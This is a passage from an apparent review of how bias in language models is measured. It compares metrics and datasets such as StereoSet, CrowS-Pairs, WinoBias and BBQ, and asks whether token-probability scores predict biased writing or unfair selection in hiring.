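Orgad and Belinkov trained one classifier and tested it on the original test set and on two balanced versions, which had equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. They balanced one version by repeating some biographies (oversampling) and the other by removing some (subsampling).

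| Metric | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive-rate gaps, summed | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| True-positive-rate gap, correlation with share of women | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision gaps, summed | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Precision gap, correlation with share of women | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

For nurses, precision is the share of people the model labels as nurses who are nurses. The correlations measure whether the gap between women and men moves in women's favour as the share of women in an occupation's training data rises. For precision, it does on the original test set, but the relationship reverses on the balanced sets.

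Suppose, for example, that a system recognises 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses. The test set also has 4,000 women and 4,000 men in other occupations, and the system mislabels 2% of these women and 1% of these men as nurses.

| Test set | Women's precision | Men's precision | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 female and 100 male nurses | 810 ÷ 890 = 91% | 80 ÷ 120 = 67% | 10 points |
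| 100 female and 100 male nurses | 90 ÷ 170 = 53% | 80 ÷ 120 = 67% | 10 points |

In both cases, the system wrongly labels 80 women as nurses. Its precision for women is about 91% when it also labels 810 correctly, but only about 53% when it labels 90 correctly. The true positive rate doesn't change because it is calculated only from actual nurses, separately for each gender.

Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced test sets for measuring bias. These are reasonable for studying what a model has learned, but the original mix may be closer to the data a deployed system would receive. The result also depends on whether the set is balanced by oversampling or subsampling. Sufficiency, which measures whether the same prediction means the same thing for women and men, fell by more than half with oversampling and rose almost fivefold with subsampling.

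Averages of word probabilities have the same weakness. Llama's raw P_exp for pronouns after stereotypical subjects is 0.35 with equal numbers of feminine and masculine subjects, but it would be 0.19 if 90% were feminine and 0.51 if 90% were masculine. Reporting P_exp separately for each gender prevents this, for the same reason that rebalancing did not change the true positive rate.

### An internal measure taken on two datasets

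Orgad and Belinkov's other experiment examined an intrinsic metric called compression, which measures how easily a classifier can extract a person's gender from a model's vectors. Orgad and other colleagues had earlier compared compression with extrinsic metrics across occupation classifiers, some of them trained with methods for reducing bias. When both kinds of metric were measured on Bias in Bios, compression accounted for 57% of the variation in sufficiency, an extrinsic metric (r² = 0.567).

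Orgad and Belinkov then measured compression on the WinoBias sentences but still measured the extrinsic metrics on Bias in Bios. The r² fell to 0.025, and none of the nine extrinsic metrics had an r² above 0.03, although some had been only weakly related to compression even when both were measured on the same dataset.

They conclude that researchers should measure intrinsic bias on text close to the model's task. The experiment didn't test any extrinsic metric on a second dataset, so it doesn't show directly that extrinsic metrics are just as fragile. But vectors and word probabilities both depend on the sentences that go into the model, so changing those sentences can affect metrics based on either. Any claim that an extrinsic result holds on another dataset needs its own test.

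### Faulty items

Comparing datasets also assumes that their items measure what they are meant to measure. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) audited four benchmarks and listed the faults in random samples of 100 items and in all 120 templates of Winogender, a coreference dataset similar to WinoBias.

| Dataset | No faults | No faults, or only basic ones |
|---|---|---|
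| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, follow-up sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Basic faults include spelling mistakes and differences in sentence length. Ignoring them barely improves the assessment of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose problems mostly concern what an item is supposed to test. "Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" takes its title from a StereoSet item that begins "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon" and is meant to test a stereotype about race. A CrowS-Pairs item compares a construction worker's wheelbarrow with a construction worker's wheelchair, but a model may prefer "wheelbarrow" only because people use wheelbarrows on building sites.

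Other faults are harder to see. For example, a pair that describes a mother as either caring or mean can't test the more harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers.

How a dataset rates depends on the standard used to judge it. When Nangia and colleagues had crowdworkers validate samples from two datasets, 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items passed, compared with 62% for StereoSet, but Blodgett and colleagues found the two about equally poor. In *COBIAS*, Govil, Jain and colleagues (2025) judged datasets by how much a model's behaviour changes when a biased statement gets more context. Winogender, the best dataset in Blodgett and colleagues' audit, and CrowS-Pairs were among the least reliable by that standard.

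Even the more generous pass rates would distort a comparison. Suppose a model picks the option labelled as the stereotype in 90% of valid items and in half of the invalid ones, which contain no real stereotype. Its preference share would be 82% on a dataset with 80% valid items and 75% on one with 62%, a seven-point difference caused only by the share of valid items.

### Agreement when the metric stays the same

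A researcher can test agreement between datasets by scoring several models on each and comparing the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared the gender items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, using pseudo-log-likelihood for both. They tested masked models and versions of those models that researchers had modified to reduce bias.

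| Version of the datasets | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.325 (not significant) |
| Edited to remove faults | 0.447 |
| Edited and balanced by type of stereotype | 0.667 |

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar weighted the items so that four types of stereotype counted equally. This was needed because the datasets emphasise different types. Roles and behaviours, such as who washes the dishes, make up 53.5% of the edited CrowS-Pairs items but 22.0% of the StereoSet ones.

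The improvement shows that some of the disagreement came from the mix of items. The mix doesn't explain all of it, because the correlation was only 0.303 and not significant within roles and behaviours, the category closest to GKnow's occupations. The evidence is also limited, since the 19 models with published scores are variants of only four.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar warn that a low score on one dataset can be a false negative. Before balancing, the unmodified ALBERT-large scored 50.27 on CrowS-Pairs, almost exactly the ideal of 50, but 62.24 on StereoSet.

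Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, applied one metric to a wider range of datasets and to newer models. Their parity gap is the average difference between a model's preference for one option and its preference for the other, so it runs from −1 to 1. These are the results on gender for Llama-3.1-70B when it had to choose between two options after reasoning step by step:

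| Dataset | Meaning of a positive gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Leans towards the stereotype | 0.61 |
| RedditBias | Leans towards the stereotype | 0.75 |
| BBQ | Leans towards the stereotype | 0.26 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | Favours women for something advantageous | 0.77 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | Attributes toxic sentences to men | 0.95 |

Every row uses the same formula and scale, but the gaps on DiscrimEvalGen and BBQ measure different behaviour, so it makes no sense to say that the model is three times as biased on DiscrimEvalGen as on BBQ.

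Marcuzzi and colleagues also compared two ways of posing the question. In a comparative question, the model might choose whether a school should hire Mary or James. In an isolated one, it might decide only whether the school should hire Mary. The same model's gap on DiscrimEvalGen fell from 0.77 with comparative questions to about zero with isolated ones. The same metric on the same scenarios can therefore give opposite impressions if the wording of the task changes.

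Model rankings agree only between some datasets. The rank correlation, calculated from the published gaps of ten models, is about 0.91 between StereoSet and RedditBias, which both use pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. It is about −0.25 between StereoSet and BBQ, whose questions describe a situation and ask who did something. With ten models, a correlation of −0.25 is indistinguishable from no relationship. Agreement seems to depend more on whether the datasets are built similarly than on whether they share the label "gender bias".

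### Agreement between whole benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of ability and safety. Model rankings from different bias benchmarks often had correlations near or below zero. Gender and race results from the same benchmark agreed more closely than gender results from two different benchmarks.

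Accuracy on the bias test BBQ may not mainly measure bias. BBQ asks questions such as which of two people is strong when the text doesn't say, and a model can get them wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests.

Desai and colleagues don't treat weak correlations as proof of bad benchmarks, because bias may have several parts that don't rise and fall together. This is a fair defence of the benchmarks, but it doesn't help anyone compare their scores. If two tests measure different parts of bias, a model's rank on one is weak evidence of its rank on the other.

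Their benchmarks also differ in both dataset and metric, so we can't tell from the study which causes a disagreement. The same problem affects *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025), in which Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues ranked five models with three methods. Although they used the same nationalities throughout, Llama-3.1-8b came last on BBQ, second when another model judged its answers, and third on a test of sentiment. They argue that rankings matter more than absolute scores because companies choose among the models on offer, but their own results show that rankings can depend on the method as much as scores do.

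Chance doesn't explain every reversal in how datasets rank models. *BiAxisBias* (2026) lists nine pairs of recent models whose order on CrowS-Pairs is reversed on another dataset. For at least five of these pairs, the confidence intervals exclude zero on both datasets.

### Holding the metric or the dataset fixed

Orgad and Belinkov advise holding either the metric or the dataset fixed. A researcher might run one metric on several datasets, then run another metric on the same datasets. Any difference between two datasets under the same metric has to come from their sentences, labels or candidate words, while any difference between two metrics on the same dataset has to come from the formula.

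Scoring different datasets in a similar way makes it possible to trace disagreements between their results, but the scores still don't measure the same thing. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) scored CrowS-Pairs with masked-token probabilities, much as StereoSet does, instead of pseudo-log-likelihood. This made the scoring of its two tests more similar, but its CrowS-Pairs scores can no longer be compared with those from Nangia and colleagues.

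Keeping the metric fixed across datasets means keeping its calculation the same, not just its name. Two values of Δ come from the same metric only if both use raw probabilities or both use renormalised ones, both keep the sign or both drop it, and both choose the words in the same way.

The safest comparison is between the same model before and after a change, using the same metric and the same sentences. The labels, the third word and the faulty items are then identical on both sides, so they can't create a difference, though faulty items can still make a real change look smaller. The size of the change applies only to that dataset. Llama's P_exp, for example, fell by 20.63 points on one dataset and 2.66 on another.

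The direction of a change is easier to compare across datasets because it needs no common unit, but the directions don't always match. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's scores before balancing allow 15 comparisons between a modified model and its original. The StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores moved in the same direction in nine comparisons and in opposite directions in five, and the CrowS-Pairs score didn't change in the other one. Scores fell in 12 of the 15 comparisons on each dataset, so about ten agreements would be expected even if the two were unrelated. Balancing the items raised the rank correlation but left the number of agreements at nine.

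Some of those changes are smaller than one point and may be noise, but others are larger. One method, which adds small trainable modules to the network, lowered BERT-base's score from 55.98 to 51.09 on CrowS-Pairs but raised it from 62.24 to 63.64 on StereoSet. Testing on CrowS-Pairs alone would have suggested that the method reduced bias. The case for a general effect is much stronger when scores on several unlike datasets move in the same direction and each change is larger than chance would produce.

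Model rankings need the same check, and averaging the scores first would hide any disagreement between datasets. By %exp, Llama leads Olmo by what appears to be a single prompt on GKnow's stereotypical prompts, while Olmo leads by three items out of 104 on StereoSet. These results give no reason to rank either model above the other.

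## Whether these measures predict what a model writes

Orgad and Belinkov favour extrinsic metrics because they measure something closer to harm than distances between vectors. But predicting a single word is still very different from writing a bedtime story or a reference letter, or making a hiring decision. A company choosing a model wants to know whether a small gap between the probabilities of "she" and "he" means the model will also write balanced stories and treat job applicants fairly.

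### Short tests and bedtime stories

Lum and colleagues (ACL 2025) examined whether bias benchmarks predict what a model writes, focusing on how models connect gender with occupations. They compared one of the usual benchmarks with three writing tasks. They call such benchmarks "trick tests", meaning contrived scenarios with little connection to real use.

The short test comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt is only an occupation and a verb, such as "accountant is", and the score depends on how the model divides its probability between masculine and feminine words. Lum and colleagues used 40 occupations from WinoBias, half with mostly female workers and half with mostly male ones. They chose this test over StereoSet because it is easier to turn into a longer task.

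They calculated three metrics:

$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_{o} |p^m_o - p^f_o| \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_{o} (p^m_o - p^f_o) \qquad \text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_{o} (p^s_o - p^a_o)$$

$O$ is the number of occupations, and $p^m_o$ and $p^f_o$ are the masculine and feminine shares for occupation $o$. $p^s_o$ is the share that matches the occupation's stereotype, and $p^a_o$ is the other share. All three measures are gaps between renormalised probabilities. Neutrality uses the absolute gap, while skew and stereotype use signed gaps.

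The writing tasks use the same occupations:

- **Bedtime stories:** the model writes about a child who grows up to be a nurse, for example, starting from "Once upon a time". The limit is 1,000 tokens.
- **User personas:** it writes a profile of a fictional nurse who uses a product based on a language model. Designers use such profiles to think about their customers. The prompt asks for the person's name, age and gender, among other things, and the limit is 150 tokens.
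- **Language exercises:** it writes a paragraph about a nurse for someone learning English, with many third-person pronouns. The limit is 100 tokens.

A story has no single probability to put into the formulas, so Lum and colleagues generated 30 texts for each occupation and task, or 64 with the Flan-PaLM models. They dropped texts without gendered pronouns, so stories told with "they" don't count in a model's favor. They classified each remaining text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were masculine, and as female otherwise. They then used the proportions of male and female texts in place of the probabilities.

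They tested nine models: three sizes of Llama-2, four sizes of Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B. They couldn't get next-word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so the short test covers only seven. The table shows the rank correlations between the short test and each writing task.

| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
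| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The correlations average 0.12, and no metric or task has only positive ones. Among the three sizes of Llama-2, the 13-billion-parameter model scored as the least biased on the short test. It was also the least biased on the writing tasks in three of nine comparisons, as many matches as random picks would be expected to produce. Among all seven models, the least biased model on the short test was never the least biased on the writing tasks. Random picks would match about once in nine comparisons and miss all nine about a quarter of the time, so the short test did no better than chance, but not clearly worse.

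Lum and colleagues call the model with the lowest score "least biased", even when the score is negative, so a model that wrote only about women would count as the least biased on skew. The rank correlations avoid this problem because, for skew, they measure only whether models that lean further towards men on the short test also do so in their texts.

The study also covers only seven models, so a rank correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. The study therefore gives a company no reason to trust the short test, but it doesn't prove that the test is useless. Random variation in the texts matters less, because with 30 texts for each of 40 occupations, the 95% margin of error for skew and stereotype is at most about 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1.

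This short test may also be an unusually weak example of a token measure. Lum and colleagues ran it on the chat versions of Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM, which probably assign very little probability to any of the listed words after a fragment like "accountant is". Renormalising the probabilities would hide how low they were.

### Disagreement among the writing tasks

Bias scores from the three writing tasks are also barely correlated with one another. Averaged over the three metrics, the rank correlation is 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. With correlations this low, no single score can have a correlation above about 0.6 with all three tasks. The short test therefore failed partly because there was no general level of bias for it to predict.

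Some of the differences between tasks may come from their prompts. The persona prompt includes an explicit request for the person's gender, and Gao and Kreiss found that mentioning gender changes which pronouns a model uses.

The short test does better at showing which occupations a model connects with each gender. In the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Lum and colleagues compared the results for the 40 occupations within each Llama-2 model. Both kinds of test showed a strong feminine lean for housekeepers and receptionists and a strong masculine lean for construction workers and carpenters. When they averaged over ten wordings of each prompt, the rank correlations for skew ranged from 0.33 to 0.66.

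They describe the correlations across occupations as generally close to zero, but that description covers all three metrics and includes comparisons of one wording with the average of ten. For skew, these mixed comparisons average almost exactly zero, while comparing one wording with one, or ten with ten, gives positive results in all three models. This difference is hard to explain, so the table may contain an error. If the positive results are right, the short test can reveal that a model treats receptionists as women, even though it can't show which of two models is less biased.

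### The word that settles a story's gender

Lum and colleagues print sample stories about a child who becomes an auditor. The stories from all three Llama-2 models start with a little boy. The word "boy" establishes the child's gender before the first pronoun, and the model never has to continue the phrase "auditor is".

A researcher could instead give the model the bedtime prompt, add "there was a little", and compare the probabilities of "boy" and "girl". This prediction gap should come much closer to the proportion of stories about boys, at least for stories that start this way, because it measures the model's prediction at the word that makes the story about a boy or a girl. Lum and colleagues' results aren't evidence against this measure. Their short and long tests use different prompts and different ways of measuring the model's answer, so either difference could explain the low correlations.

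### Misgendering in predictions and in writing

*Agree to Disagree?* uses prompts that are much more similar to each other. It tests whether models use the right pronoun for a person whose pronoun the text has already given, and converts three datasets so that each has one version based on probabilities and one based on what the model writes.

Two of the datasets, MISGENDERED and RUFF, consist of texts with a blank. One text gives Reise's pronouns as "xe/xem/xyrs" and continues: "Reise was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion." "Xe" is a neopronoun, a recently coined alternative to "he" and "she". In the probability version, the researchers put forms of "he", "she", "they" and "xe" in the blank and check which one makes the whole text most probable. In the writing version, they cut the text off before the blank, let the model continue, and check the first pronoun it writes. They also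 try filling the blank with the correct pronoun and letting the model continue from the end of the text.

The third dataset, TANGO, already tested models by having them continue a text. One text introduces Jaime, an American actor, with the pronoun "they", and a small Llama model referred to Jaime as "she" in its continuation. To make a version that measures probabilities, the researchers blanked out the pronoun in each model's continuation.

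Across six models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families, the two methods gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases, and in 24.2% of cases with the pronoun "xe".

Two methods can agree in about 80% of cases by chance. If each method marked 90% of cases as correct and their results were unrelated, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The researchers therefore also report Matthews correlations, which are 0 when two sets of yes-or-no results are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. On MISGENDERED, the correlations for the different models and pronouns run from −0.05 to 0.18, so a model's result on the probability test is almost no help in predicting whether it will misgender the same person in writing. On TANGO, the correlations run from 0.40 to 0.76.

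TANGO's blanks are in sentences that the model has just written, while the other datasets use fixed sentences that the models would be unlikely to write. Some of TANGO's higher agreement comes from the test's design, because it measures probabilities for the same pronoun the model has just chosen. Still, the pattern suggests that token probabilities predict writing better in sentences that resemble the model's own. If so, GKnow's tag questions are poorly suited to predicting stories, which seldom contain sentences like "The nurse is nice, isn't she?"

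The evidence about stereotypes is indirect because every text in these datasets makes the right pronoun clear. The tests are therefore closer to GKnow's factual prompts about sisters than to its prompts about nurses.

### What human readers found

The writing tests also have faults. For *Agree to Disagree?*, two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations from MISGENDERED and RUFF and recorded whether each used the correct pronoun, misgendered the person or contained no pronoun. They agreed on 96% of the 200 continuations that both read. The automatic check, which looks only at the first pronoun, often matched their labels less than 96% of the time. It misses wrong pronouns later in the text, and it counts a pronoun as wrong even when that pronoun refers to someone else.

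Models also often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or occupation. Llama-70B did this especially with "xe". The probability test can't detect this avoidance because it forces a choice among pronouns. A preference share has the same limitation when the most probable word is not a candidate.

Other continuations misgendered people without using a pronoun. After a text stating that Elizabeth's pronouns are "he/him/his", some models wrote that Elizabeth was a girl. Neither automatic test counts this. The researchers add that whether a word like "girl" misgenders someone depends on the person, since pronouns don't always determine which gendered nouns someone uses.

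Some of the 20.2% conflict may therefore come from mistakes in scoring the writing. When a token measure disagrees with an automatic writing test, the error may be in the test.

### Token probability and textual entailment

Researchers who distrust word probabilities could look for a task that is closer to ordinary use but still easy to run on many models. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) tests one candidate, textual entailment, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

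Felkner and colleagues started from WinoQueer, a dataset of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people collected through a survey of that community. Its original metric is a preference share like the one in CrowS-Pairs. For the new version, they wrote 38,144 sets of three sentences. In one set, the model judges whether "Riley is just confused" follows from "Riley is nonbinary", and then whether it follows from "Riley is cisgender". The right answer is always that the sentence neither follows from the other nor contradicts it. Both versions use the same stereotypes, so any difference in results has to come from the test method.

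Felkner and colleagues tested 17 models from seven families: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Each model first had extra training on about 400,000 ordinary entailment examples. Each test item then produced six probabilities, three for each starting sentence. There is no obvious way to combine these into one score, so they tried 11 methods.

None of the 11 came close to matching the token scores. The best had an R² of 0.14, which means that the token scores accounted for 14% of the variation in the entailment scores. The entailment scores didn't match each other well either, since only ten of the 55 possible pairs had an R² of 0.5 or more. BERT-large, in its uncased version, shows how much the formula matters:

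| Score for BERT-large (50 is unbiased) | Result |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 64.1 |
| How often the stereotype follows more strongly from the minority identity | 69.4 |
| The same, after subtracting the probability of "neither" | 43.5 |

The last two rows use the same predictions, but one shows a strong bias and the other a lean in the opposite direction.

Felkner and colleagues also tested versions of the older models that had further training on news or social media text to reduce bias. The token scores fell in every case, while the entailment scores often rose. The researchers take this as a sign that entailment is less predictable. That may be true, but the extra training acted directly on word predictions, so it was likely to change the token scores. The entailment scores were measured after another round of training, which could have changed the bias again and which the researchers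 ran only once per model.

They conclude that neither method is always better and that there are no grounds for replacing token probability with entailment. This is fair, but it's a limited defence of token measures, because they treat token probability as an acceptable baseline and don't check either method against texts or decisions that affect people. Token scores were also more sensitive than entailment scores to the word used for the comparison group, such as "straight" or "cisgender", though the choice of word shouldn't matter.

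### From biased scores to scarce places

Hiring adds another step between a model's predictions and harm, because an employer with one vacancy must reject the other applicants. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) examines whether bias in a model's scores predicts who gets a limited number of places.

Cyberey and colleagues had ten open models score candidates in two tasks. The first was judging whether a résumé suited a job. The names on the résumés indicated gender and ethnicity, and each pool had one candidate from each of eight groups, such as Black women and Hispanic men. The second was grading English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring candidates in many rounds and calculated how much the proportion selected differed between groups.

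They compared those differences with several bias metrics. The average score gap is one group's mean score minus another's. Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance measure how far apart two groups' score distributions are. Across all pairs with one candidate from each group, rank-biserial correlation is the proportion that one group wins minus the proportion it loses.

| Bias metric | Correlation with selection gap, résumés | Correlation with selection gap, essays |
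|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The common metrics worked for essays but failed for résumés. Cyberey and colleagues suggest this is because the résumé scores were heavily lopsided, with a few extremely low ones.

Suppose a man and a woman compete for one job in each of ten rounds, and the higher score wins. The woman always scores 0.60, while the man scores 0.62 nine times and 0.42 once. Both average 0.60, so the average gap is zero, but the man gets the job nine times out of ten. The rank-biserial correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which equals the gap in selection rates.

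When two candidates compete for one job, whoever wins the pair gets the job, so some of the metric's success on the résumés comes from the small pools. The metric can fail in a larger pool. If four men score 0.90, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 and four women all score 0.60, the women win 12 of the 16 man-woman pairs, but a man gets the only job. The metric still did well on the essays, where each pool had 110 candidates.

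On the résumé task, the common metrics often ranked models with larger selection gaps as fairer than models with smaller ones.

The average gap resembles P_exp minus P_opp, and the rank-biserial correlation resembles %exp minus %opp. Preference shares can exaggerate the lean of a nearly balanced model such as model A. But when only the top scorer is selected, a tiny preference decides the outcome, so counting preferences predicts it better. The models' scores contained the information needed to predict unfair selection, but averaging the scores discarded it.

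### Reasons to keep using token measures

Token measures take little compute. The short test needed 120 predictions for the three Llama-2 models, one for each pairing of model and occupation. Lum and colleagues generated 10,800 texts with the same models, up to 4.5 million tokens in total.

Word probabilities are also exact and repeatable. Someone who runs the same open model on the same prompt will get practically the same probabilities, whereas 30 new stories will give a slightly different count. Lum and colleagues therefore show no error bars for the short test. But this holds only if the prompt's wording stays the same. When they tried ten wordings of each prompt, the results varied significantly more for the short test than for any of the writing tasks.

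Researchers can use token measures before they know what a model will be used for. Felkner and colleagues point out that a developer choosing among many base models can't fine-tune all of them for a task just to compare their biases. A writing test would also be hard to run at that stage, because base models don't reliably follow a request for a story.

Complicated prompts can also hide what a model has learned. Lum and colleagues cite evidence that prompts asking a model to judge language don't always reveal abilities that appear in more direct tests, and they give this as a reason why standard benchmarks will remain useful.

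Token measures are most useful for comparing a model before and after a change, as Veloso and Schütze did when they switched off neurons, because they have no sampling noise that could hide a small effect. A developer making such a change needs to know whether a fall in the token measure brings a fall in biased writing from the same model. Lum and colleagues' correlations don't test this directly, because they compare different models. Felkner and colleagues' modified models are the closest test here, and the results are not reassuring, since the token scores fell while the entailment scores often rose.

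A developer with 20 ways of reducing bias could still use token measures to rule out those that have no effect or that damage the model's handling of factual gender. Generating thousands of stories with the two or three that remain would then be practical.
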